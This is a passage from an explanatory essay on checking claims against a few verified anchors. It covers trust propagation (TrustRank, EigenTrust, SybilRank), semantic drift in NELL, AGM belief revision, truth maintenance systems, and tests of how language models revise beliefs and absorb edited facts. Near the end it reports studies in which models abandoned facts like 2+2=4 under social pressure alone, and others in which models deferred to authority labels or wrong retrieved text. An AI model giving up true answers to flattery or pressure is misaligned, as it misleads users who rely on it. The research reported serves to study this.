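Ten ideal questions also leave no redundancy. If each check is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%, and one wrong answer eliminates the true world-view. Repeating the questions would help if the mistakes are independent, though it would offset part of the reduction in the number of checks.

### When the truth is not on the list

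Both methods assume that one of the candidates is true. A single false relation can rule out the true candidate before the first check, as the guidebook's wrong year did for the historian. The true answer can also be missing from the candidates because a table of ratings has six underlying traits rather than the assumed five, or because fewer points are genuine than the algorithm assumes.

The ten questions are then likely to single out a false world-view, with no sign that anything is wrong. In the ideal case, each of the 1,000 candidates matches a different one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to the ten questions. If each set is equally likely to be the true one, there is a 98% chance that some candidate matches all ten true answers. That candidate may still be wrong about most of the claims the supervisor didn't check.

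Random checks are much better at exposing this. If every candidate is wrong on at least 20% of the claims, the chance that any of the 1,000 survives 199 checks is less than one in 10¹⁶. The supervisor ends up with no candidates and knows her list is bad. But she may throw away a useful answer, because a candidate that is wrong on only 3% of the claims has a 0.2% chance of surviving. She could instead keep the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Measuring the error rates of all 1,000 candidates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take at most 2,120 random checks.

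Combining the two methods takes fewer checks than random checking alone. The supervisor can use ten chosen questions to pick a candidate and then test only that one on new, randomly chosen claims. If it is wrong on more than 5% of all claims, its chance of passing 59 such checks is below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. These 69 checks give her the same assurance about a candidate that passes as 199 random checks would, and this assurance doesn't depend on the truth being on the list. If the candidate fails, she has to reject or correct it, and the checks won't identify a replacement. She also has to draw the random sample from a pool that includes every kind of claim she plans to rely on, because the checks provide no assurance about claims outside that pool.

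## What happens when trust spreads from a few chosen sources?

A supervisor may not know of a strict relation between two claims, such as "agree" or "differ", but still know that one source vouches for another, as when a web page links to a second page, one user rates another, or two people become friends online. Each link gives some reason to expect the second source to be about as reliable as the first. Several systems use such links to extend judgments about a few checked sources to millions of unchecked ones. Some of those sources belong to spammers and fraudsters, so these systems also show how well a few checked sources work when someone is trying to exploit the links.

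### Good pages seldom link to bad ones

PageRank ranks web pages by giving a high score to pages that other high-scoring pages link to. Spammers exploited this by creating many pages that all linked to the one they wanted to promote. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed starting from a few sites that a person had checked. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which they call *approximate isolation*. Bad pages often link to good ones, so a link is evidence only about the page it leads to.

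People tend to choose links less carefully on pages that have hundreds of them, so TrustRank divides a page's trust equally among the pages it links to. It also reduces trust at every step, because pages further from a checked one are less certain to be good. The trust *t* of a page *p* is

$$t(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\, d(p)$$

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor α is usually 0.85. The last term gives a fixed amount of trust to the seeds only, divided in equal shares *d*(*p*) that add up to 1.

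Suppose page 1 is the only seed and links only to page 2, which links only to page 3. Page 1 gets 0.15 from the supply, and pages 2 and 3 get 0.128 and 0.108, each 85% of the score before it. If page 1 linked to ten pages, page 2 would get only 0.013. These scores are useful for comparing pages, but they are not probabilities that a page is good.

Spam pages that link only to one another can recirculate trust but can't create any. If links from outside bring the group an amount *F* in each round, its total *S* is at most 0.85*S* + *F*, so *S* is at most 6.7 times *F*. A group with no links from outside gets no trust, however many pages it has. In ordinary PageRank, by contrast, every page receives an equal share of the supply, so a spammer can gain by adding pages.

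The seeds have to reach as much of the web as possible. To find candidates, Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank with every link reversed, so that a site scored highly if it led to many sites that in turn led to many others. Spammers' sites were common near the top of the ranking, because some spammers had copied a web directory with all its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They checked the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable organization such as a university, a company or a government body.

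From these 178 seeds, TrustRank scored the 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. To test the scores, one of the researchers judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, drawn from 20 groups ordered by PageRank. Of these sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. When sites were ordered by TrustRank instead and divided into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

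TrustRank did less well further down the ranking. The sites in its top ten groups were 86% good, compared with 82% for the whole sample, and they included only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they got zero trust however good they were.

A good site can also link to a bad one by mistake, as when spammers post links on an unmoderated message board. In a seven-page example from the paper, the human checker rejects a bad page as a seed, but the page still scores 0.13, above a good page's 0.12, because a good seed links to it. Rejection denies the page a share of the trust given directly to seeds but doesn't stop it from receiving trust through links.

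### Groups that vouch for themselves

Ratings can spread trust in the same way. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a system for networks whose users, called *peers*, share files, some of them fake. Each peer *i* counts its good downloads from peer *j*, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the total for all peers, so that its ratings add up to 1. If *i*'s results for three peers are +6, +2 and −3, its ratings of them are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The division stops a dishonest peer from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. However, because negative results become zero, peers with a bad record get the same rating as strangers.

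A peer's overall trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the trust of the peer that gave it, plus a supply for a few *pre-trusted peers*:

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i + a\, p_j$$

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is *i*'s rating of *j*, *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the supply, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose a group of dishonest peers give good ratings only to one another and get none from honest peers. If *P* is the group's share of the supply and *S* is its total trust, then *S* = (1 − *a*)*S* + *aP*, so *S* = *P*. With no pre-trusted member, the group has no trust. If one of three pre-trusted peers belongs to the group, the group holds a third of the trust in the network, whatever the value of *a*. Good ratings from honest peers would add to that.

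Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of roughly a hundred peers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of the peers were dishonest and vouched for one another, around 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Roughly half of that 10% came from honest peers, which the researchers set to upload a bad file 5% of the time. The share of fake downloads rose to 28% when dishonest peers uploaded genuine files half of the time.

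The most efficient attack used spies, who uploaded only genuine files and gave all their good ratings to peers that uploaded fakes. To spread 5,000 fake files this way, the dishonest peers had to supply about 400 genuine ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer uploaded both kinds. EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings, and nothing about the spies' files showed that their ratings were dishonest.

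Kamvar and colleagues warn that a dishonest pre-trusted peer would compromise the results, but none of their simulations includes one. They suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers.

### Why distrust does not chain

TrustRank and EigenTrust both discard negative verdicts, wasting the work that went into them. Passing distrust along links as a negative number would use these verdicts, but it can produce unjustified trust. For yes-or-no claims, two "differ" relations in a row make an "agree", just as −1 times −1 makes 1. By the same rule, if Ann distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Carl, Ann would trust Carl. This makes sense if Ben is reliably wrong, but if he just has poor judgment, his opinion of Carl tells Ann little. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) add in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* that Ann might even conclude that Carl is worse than Ben, because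 even Ben doesn't respect him.

Multiplying around a cycle also gives absurd results. If Ann trusts Ben, Ben trusts Carl and Carl distrusts Ann, the product is −1, so Ann distrusts herself. Negative ratings also break the probabilistic interpretation of EigenTrust scores. In that interpretation, a random walker follows ratings from peer to peer and sometimes returns to a pre-trusted one, and a peer's score is the long-run chance of finding the walker there. With a negative rating, the walker would have a negative probability of following that link, which is impossible.

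Guha and colleagues tested three treatments of distrust on data from Epinions, a review site whose users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The data covered about 132,000 people and 841,000 links, 85% of which expressed trust. In each trial, the researchers hid one link and predicted its sign from the rest. Always predicting trust would be wrong about 15% of the time on all hidden links and 50% of the time on a balanced set with equal numbers of both kinds. With the settings that gave the lowest error overall, the results were:

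| Treatment of distrust | Wrong, all hidden links | Wrong, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Applied for one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Passed along chains | 7.9% | 18.0% |

Under the one-step rule, trust can pass through several people, but distrust affects only the person it names, and nobody relies on that person's opinions. Passing distrust along chains did slightly better than this rule in some versions that gave short chains more weight. At worst, passing distrust along chains was wrong on more than 36% of all hidden links, over twice the error rate of always predicting trust.

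A supervisor can follow the one-step rule with any set of sources. If she finds that a source is unreliable, she should stop using it as evidence, but she shouldn't assume that whatever it denies is true.

### Friendships between real and fake accounts

Social networks have a similar problem with fake accounts. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, introduces SybilRank, a method for detecting them that spreads trust through friendships. ("Sybil" is a common term for a fake identity.) SybilRank gives a fixed amount of trust to known real accounts. In each step, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends, and the process stops after a number of steps proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts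 by the result.

Trust can reach the fake accounts only through friendships between real and fake ones, which Cao and colleagues call *attack edges*. A rough calculation shows why this limits how many fakes can rank with the real accounts. Once trust has spread evenly among the real accounts, each friendship carries about the same amount *c* in each step. If there are *g* attack edges, about *gc* reaches the fake accounts in each step, and at most *wgc* in *w* steps. To rank with the real accounts, a fake account needs at least *c* for each of its friends, so no more than about *wg* fakes can do so. With 16 steps and 100 attack edges, that is about 1,600 fakes, however many the attacker creates. Cao and colleagues prove a limit of order *g* log *n*, assuming that attackers place the attack edges at random and that trust spreads quickly among real accounts.

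The process must stop early, because otherwise trust would even out over the whole network and a fake account would have as much trust per friend as a real one. TrustRank and EigenTrust prevent this by returning some trust to the seeds in every round, but this favors accounts close to a seed. In one simulation with five seeds, EigenTrust gave more than 9,400 of 10,000 real accounts so little trust that their scores looked like those of fake accounts.

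Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Because trust spreads slowly between communities with few links to each other, they first used a program to find the large communities and then chose seeds in each, inspecting only about 100 accounts. Samples from the ranking showed that nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell to about half and then to about a tenth. They attribute this to fakes that had befriended many real users. They could not publish an estimate of how many fakes the method missed, because Tuenti's figures were confidential.

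Later systems used more information about individual links. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives those users' links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Cao and Yang (2013) proposed SybilFence, which adds negative feedback from users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method at Facebook that uses data on who receives a new account's friend requests and how they respond. It could identify fake accounts after only a few requests, before they had many friendships to analyze.

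Cao and colleagues recommend many seeds, while Kamvar and colleagues recommend very few. Suppose each seed has a 2% chance of being bad. With three seeds, there is a 6% chance that at least one is bad, and each bad seed controls a third of the supply of trust. With 100 seeds, there is an 87% chance that at least one is bad, but each controls only 1%. Bad seeds control 2% of the supply on average in both cases, so using more seeds doesn't reduce the expected error, but it makes bad seeds much less likely to control a large share. More seeds can also cover more communities. Using very few makes sense only if checking each one more carefully greatly reduces the chance of a mistake.

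### One wrong entry recruits others

People choose the links in these systems, but a program that learns from its own conclusions creates links as it goes, so a wrong answer can lead it to adopt false relations as well. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), whose output Pujara and colleagues cleaned with probabilistic soft logic, is a well-documented example. It started with a list of categories and relations, about a dozen examples of each, and access to the web (Mitchell, *Never Ending Language Learning*). It began running around the clock on January 12, 2010, with occasional help from human trainers. By 2018, it had collected 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score (Mitchell and colleagues, *Never-ending learning*, 2018).

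Suppose such a program is collecting names of birds and mistakenly accepts Kyrgyzstan, as one of NELL's extractors did. It finds the phrase "the president of Kyrgyzstan" on many pages and infers that "the president of" tends to come before the name of a bird. It then adds Kazakhstan and France, and the phrases around those names bring in more countries. Researchers call this *semantic drift*. TrustRank's damping weakens a mistake with every link, but a program that treats each accepted entry as a seed doesn't weaken the error as it spreads.

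A safeguard can keep drift under control without catching every error, as long as each wrong entry causes fewer than one new error on average. If each wrong entry causes 1.5 more in the next round, a single mistake grows to 171 wrong entries after ten rounds and keeps growing. If a safeguard blocks half of those new errors, each wrong entry causes only 0.75 more on average, and the expected total never exceeds about four.

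NELL had one such safeguard, because it learned many categories together under rules such as "nothing is both a bird and a country". If France is one of the original examples of a country, the program can reject it as a bird, which also casts doubt on the phrase that suggested it. This works only if the categories include the one the wrong entries belong to. The same rule can also preserve an error, because if the program accepts Kyrgyzstan as a bird first, it may reject it as a country.

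Human correction was the other safeguard. According to Mitchell's slides, NELL's accuracy, averaged over 31 categories and relations, improved from January 2010 to November 2014 while its collection grew to tens of millions of beliefs. People gave an average of 2.4 corrections per month for each category or relation, or about 140 each over 58 months, more than ten times the dozen examples that NELL started with. Since the constraints and the corrections worked together, it's unclear from the improvement how much each contributed. Even with both, many of the facts that NELL had already accepted were still wrong when Pujara and colleagues analyzed them in 2013.

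NELL therefore needed a steady supply of new anchors as well as the original examples. Early corrections also prevent more errors than late ones. In the example where each wrong entry produces 1.5 new errors, removing the first mistake before the next round prevents the other 170, while removing one of the newest entries after ten rounds leaves 170 in place. A language model that trains on its own unchecked answers runs a similar risk, since it can learn its mistakes as if they were correct.

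## When a verified fact and an inferred relation conflict, which should give way?

NELL's trainers could see which entry was wrong, but a supervisor often learns only that her notes contradict one another. Suppose the historian is studying a second bridge, and her notes contain three items:

- A: the bridge charged tolls in 1895. She checked this in a county ledger.
- A implies B: if the bridge charged tolls in 1895, it had a toll house that year. She inferred this from other bridges in the county.
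- Not B: the bridge had no toll house in 1895. She checked this in a dated photograph.

At least one item is wrong, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction:

| She drops | She then believes | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | No tolls and no toll house | The ledger entry belongs to another bridge |
| A implies B | Tolls but no toll house | The innkeeper collected the tolls |
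| Not B | Tolls and a toll house | The photograph has the wrong date |

Each of these repairs is as small as possible, and logic doesn't determine which one she should make. She also can't consistently suspend judgment on the item she drops, because the other two always imply that it is false.

### Ranking beliefs

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such repairs in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set*, *K*, which contains everything that follows logically from it. If Cn(*X*) stands for all the logical consequences of *X*, there are three ways to change *K*:

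- *Expansion*, $K + p$, adds the claim *p* and removes nothing, so $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$.
- *Contraction*, $K \div p$, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows.
- *Revision*, $K * p$, adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it.

Before the historian finds the photograph, her belief set contains A, "A implies B" and therefore B. If she simply expanded it by "not B", it would contain a contradiction, from which every claim follows. The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

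$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept "not B", she first contracts by B, which means giving up A or the rule, and then adds "not B". AGM theory requires every revision to satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ |
| Success | The result contains the new claim | $p \in K * p$ |
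| Inclusion | Revision adds no more than expansion would | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ |
| Vacuity | If *p* fits the old beliefs, revision just adds it | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ |
| Consistency | The result is consistent if *p* is | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K * p$ |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent claims have the same effect | If $p$ and $q$ are equivalent, $K * p = K * q$ |

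The most disputed postulate for contraction is *recovery*, $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$, which requires that removing a claim and then putting it back restores every original belief. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

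The postulates allow the historian to give up either A or the rule. To choose, she needs a ranking that Gärdenfors called *epistemic entrenchment*, in which the beliefs that rank lowest go first. If *p* < *q* means that *q* is more entrenched than *p*, then a belief *q* survives contraction by *p* when

$$p < (p \lor q)$$

where ∨ means "or". (The formula makes an exception for logical truths, which nobody can give up.) When the historian contracts by B, the rule's survival depends on how B compares with "B, or A implies B". That longer claim is logically equivalent to "A implies B", so the rule survives if it is more entrenched than B. If B's only support is A and the rule together, B ranks level with the weaker of them. The stronger one then survives and the weaker one goes, while a tie can cost her both.

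Which belief gives way therefore depends entirely on the ranking, and AGM theory doesn't supply one. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the theory gives limited guidance on how to get such preferences from users, data or experts. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their explanatory power and overall informational value, which generally puts laws of nature above single facts. Applied to the historian's notes, this could mean keeping a rule of thumb about toll houses and giving up the ledger.

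Most people would do the opposite. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 participants everyday conflicts between a rule, a fact and a new observation, and asked them to explain what had happened. In the simplest problems, which had the same form as the historian's, 82% of the classifiable explanations changed or dropped the rule and 18% changed or dropped the fact. People can easily think of an exception to a rule, such as a worried person who can still concentrate. But the experiment used everyday generalizations, which have exceptions, so it doesn't show that people would give up a law of physics as readily.

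### Must the newest claim win?

The success postulate always requires accepting the newest information. If the historian finds the photograph last, she has to accept "not B" and choose between A and the rule. If she finds the ledger last, she has to accept A and choose between the rule and the photograph. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so the order in which she visited the archives shouldn't decide which item she has to keep.

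Several *non-prioritized* theories allow her to reject the new claim. In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, she protects some core beliefs from change and accepts a new claim only if it is consistent with them. In *credibility-limited revision*, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues studied in 2001, she decides in advance which claims are credible enough to accept, and any other claim leaves her beliefs unchanged. *Selective revision* lets her accept part of a claim. For example, she might accept that the photograph shows no toll house at the north end of the bridge without concluding that there was none at the south end.

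*Semi-revision* comes closest to what a careful researcher does. She adds the new claim to her notes even if it contradicts them, then restores consistency by dropping whichever items have the least value, possibly including the new one. In its simplest form, the method works on a *belief base*, a list of the beliefs she holds in their own right, without those that merely follow from them. This form can't use AGM's closed belief sets, because every contradictory closed set contains every claim, so she couldn't tell what had been in hers.

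A belief base also records differences that a closed set omits. Suppose two historians both believe that a bridge and its toll house opened before 1900. One has checked both dates. The other has checked only the bridge's date and relies on a guidebook's report that the two opened on the same side of 1900. Their closed belief sets are identical. If they now learn that the bridge opened in 1905, the first still believes the toll house opened before 1900, while the second, if he keeps trusting the guidebook, concludes that it opened after 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a political example of the same form to show that belief bases contain information about how people hold their beliefs.

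### What recorded reasons make possible

In a *foundations theory* of belief change, every belief needs a reason, and people should drop a belief when its last reason fails. In a *coherence theory*, a belief only has to fit with the others, so people should keep as many beliefs as they consistently can and needn't remember where each came from. Gärdenfors presented AGM as a coherence theory. The computer scientist Jon Doyle had built the foundations approach into software in 1979.

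Researchers often match belief bases with foundations theories and closed sets with coherence theories, but the encyclopedia rejects this pairing. A closed set that contains "Paris is the capital of France" also contains "Paris or Rome is the capital of France". Coherence theorists would hardly count the second claim as support for the first, since people believe the second only because they believe the first.

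Doyle's program was a *truth maintenance system*, which stores the reasons for each conclusion. Suppose the historian has inferred from B that a toll keeper lived beside the bridge. If she drops the rule, the system withdraws B, which depended on it, and then the conclusion about the keeper. If a census also lists a keeper at that address, that conclusion still has a reason and stays. In 1986, Johan de Kleer introduced an *assumption-based* version, which labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. The historian could use these labels to compare which conclusions she would lose under each of the three repairs before choosing one, but she could not tell from them which item is wrong.

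Researchers have recently applied this idea to AI agents, which store notes from earlier conversations and may act on them long after the reasons for them have ceased to hold. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for such notes. It keeps withdrawn notes because they may still correctly answer questions about the past. In its tests, annotations supplied the links between notes, and finding those links automatically remains future work. The system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract the reasons from dialogue, but the model receives only part of the stored notes. In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner proposes notes that a new fact may have undermined, and a verifier then checks each one against that fact. For example, a change of destination can invalidate an earlier travel recommendation, but a chat about trains does not invalidate an itinerary. Both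 stages use a model to make these judgments, so the system may miss some dependencies.

### Which item is probably wrong?

If the historian can estimate how often each kind of evidence fails, she can calculate which item to blame. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be the chances that the ledger, the photograph and the rule are wrong, before she notices the conflict. If these errors are independent, the conflict tells her only that at least one has occurred, so for each item *i*

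$$P(i \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{e_i}{1 - (1-e_1)(1-e_2)(1-e_3)}$$

With error rates of 1% for each check and 10% for the rule, the denominator, which is the probability that at least one of them is wrong, is 11.8%. There is therefore an 85% chance that the rule is wrong and an 8.5% chance for each check. These add up to slightly more than 100% because more than one item may be wrong. She should drop the rule but also note that the ledger is now more than eight times as likely to be wrong as before.

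Which claim should give way depends on the error rates, not on the labels "verified" and "inferred". If the rule failed only once in 1,000 cases, then when a conflict occurs, the probability of being wrong would be 5% for the rule and 48% for each check.

These probabilities can't serve directly as an entrenchment ranking. AGM theory requires "*p* and *q*" to be at least as entrenched as one of its two parts, but if *p* and *q* are independent and each 90% likely, "*p* and *q*" is only 81% likely, which is less than either part.

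### When to repeat a check

A supervisor might have a policy of never revising a verified fact, which amounts to screened revision with those facts as the core beliefs. In the historian's conflict, this policy is right about the ledger 91.5% of the time, but it does much worse when several independent relations contradict the same verified fact.

Suppose she has other rules about what toll bridges leave behind, such as printed lists of charges or payments in the county accounts, and a check contradicts each prediction. If the ledger is right, every one of these contradictions must come from a faulty rule or a faulty second check. With the same error rates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9%, for each contradiction. After *k* independent contradictions, the probability that the ledger is wrong is

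$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.109^k}$$

She could also repeat the check on A, using a new source that is equally reliable. The last column of this table shows how much that would raise her chance of ending up with the right answer about A, if she always accepts the more probable one:

| Contradictions | A's check is wrong | Still wrong if a repeat confirms it | Gain from repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
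| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | None |
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.1% | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 46% | 0.9% | 45 points |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 10 points |
| 4 | 98.6% | 42% | 0.4 points |

With no contradictions, repeating the check once gains her nothing, because if the two checks disagreed she would have no reason to prefer either. After one contradiction, she should repeat the check if the effort is small compared with the harm of a wrong anchor. After two, she is very unsure whether A is true, and a repeat is most useful. After three, she should treat A as probably false, although a repeat that confirmed A would reverse that. If she never revised verified facts, she would keep one that is 89% likely to be wrong and reject three pieces of evidence that are probably sound. Surveyors made this mistake when they forced accurate new surveys to fit old control points.

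The contradictions count separately only if they are independent. If all three rules come from one guidebook and are right or wrong together, the probability that the ledger is wrong is only 9.2%, barely more than after one contradiction. The repeat check must also be independent, because rereading the same ledger would catch the historian's misreading but not a clerk's error.

### Do language models revise well?

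A language model that helps with such work has to drop conclusions that have lost their support and keep the rest. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on this with a dataset called Belief-R. Each item begins with two premises, such as "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to finish". If a third premise adds that the library must be open, the model should no longer conclude that she will study late. If it adds another reason to study, such as textbooks to read, the model should keep its conclusion. In total, 1,074 questions called for a change and 670 didn't.

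Wilie and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question, and the best models scored about 50%. A model that never revised its answers would also score 50%, because it would get all the questions of one kind right and all of the other kind wrong. Models that were better at revising their answers when needed were usually worse at keeping them when no revision was needed, and asking them to reason step by step didn't significantly help.

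Some later tests use logically exact changes, so that the right answer doesn't depend on common sense. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) asked small models a question, edited one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 67% of the original questions but only 47% of the edited ones. When its first answer was right and the edit should have changed it, the model kept the old answer 60% of the time. It handled every added supporting premise correctly, but failed every time the edit removed a support or added a defeating fact. A truth maintenance system handles the removal of a support simply by following its records. Phi-4-mini did better, scoring 95% before the edits and 85% after. The study used only 20 or 30 episodes per model and had the models choose a label without writing out their reasoning.

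In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) ran a larger test with 900 conversations and nine models. The conversations used invented words so the models couldn't answer from memory, and a program computed the right answer after every new fact. In the tests of general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when new evidence supported its current belief, but only 3.5% of the time when the evidence defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening its conclusion, but revised the conclusion in only 20.3% of those cases.

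Qwen3-32B showed almost none of this bias when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without that step, it was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating evidence than on supporting evidence. With it, the gap was less than one point. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and the test included no other reasoning configurations. The bias also varied with the task. GPT-5-mini showed almost none when a property passed down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocked it.

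Models also often use poor cues to weigh conflicting sources. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting summaries, figures and forecasts, and found that they followed the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. This resembles the priority that AGM theory's success postulate gives to new information. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a person and another language model gave conflicting advice. Among the cases where the tested model changed its answer, calling the person an expert instead of a friend multiplied the odds of siding with that person by about 14. The label had a strong effect even when the expert was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier study, ClashEval, in which models replaced their own correct answer with a wrong retrieved one in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the wrong answer was implausible.

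Models can also abandon well-established facts without new evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five such facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used only social pressure and general skepticism, for example by getting a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends should trust each other. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer, but each fact was abandoned in at least one conversation. Because the researchers were looking for ways to make the models give in, the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

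A model's confidence in two conflicting claims gives a supervisor only a partial guide to which one the model will give up. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's support for a claim holds up across its other beliefs, a property closer to entrenchment than to probability. Among claims that a model considered equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

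## Does a fact taught to a language model reach what follows from it?

Researchers who tested belief revision put each new fact in the prompt, where the model could read it while answering. A supervisor may instead want the model to keep a verified fact permanently, which requires changing its *weights*, here meaning the billions of numbers set during training. Given a new fact, a surveyor or a logic program applies each relation explicitly, but nobody does this inside a model. If the historian teaches a model that the bridge opened in 1894, it may still answer that there was no bridge in 1900.

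### Putting a fact into the weights

The simplest way to teach a model a fact is *fine-tuning*, which continues its training on a sentence that states the fact, usually with a few paraphrases. Each step computes the *gradient*, the direction to move the weights that makes the sentence more probable. *Knowledge editing* makes a more targeted change. ROME treats certain layers of the model as a store that links subjects to facts about them, and overwrites one link. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) trains the model on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that presuppose the fact.

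A tester first checks whether the model can recall the fact. She can then reverse the statement, ask a question that needs the new fact and an old one, or ask about related people and places.

### Facts that run in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported the best-known failure of this kind in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description first, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

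The historian can follow "A and B differ" in either direction, but ordinary training only makes later words more probable given earlier ones, so it never teaches the model to produce Barrington's name from the film. Models trained differently do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), the model GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

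These remedies may simply teach the model a second fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the name it will later have to supply. Its measurements suggest the model stores the two directions as separate entries. Reversing every sentence would also be a mistake, since "the bridge is a landmark" doesn't mean that every landmark is the bridge. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original fact supports it.

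### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using a benchmark called RippleEdits. For example, if a model learns that the musician Prince had another brother, it should also list Prince among that brother's siblings. It should include the brother when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

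The researchers counted only edits the model could recall and questions whose original answers it had known. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across the six kinds of test. In samples of the failures, at most about a third of the answers repeated the old fact. In the rest, the model declined to answer or made a new error, so the edits had often disturbed related answers without correcting them. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights.

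*MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar gap with questions that chain several facts. On real-world updates, every method except fine-tuning recalled the new facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on chained questions fell well below the unedited model's. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped substantially, because it could state the new fact and then use it. Accuracy fell further as the number of edits grew.

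### Training on the consequences

If a model can work out consequences in writing, its trainers can add those consequences to the training data. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, do this in four steps:

1. Give the model a seed statement, and ask it to write other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
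2. Ask it how probable each statement is, including the seed.
3. Choose the most probable consistent assignment of true and false.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true.

For the third step, let *t*ⱼ be the truth value given to statement *r*ⱼ, and let *T* be the full assignment. The method chooses

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T) \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here *c*(*T*) is 0 if the seed is true and either one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true. Otherwise, it is 1.

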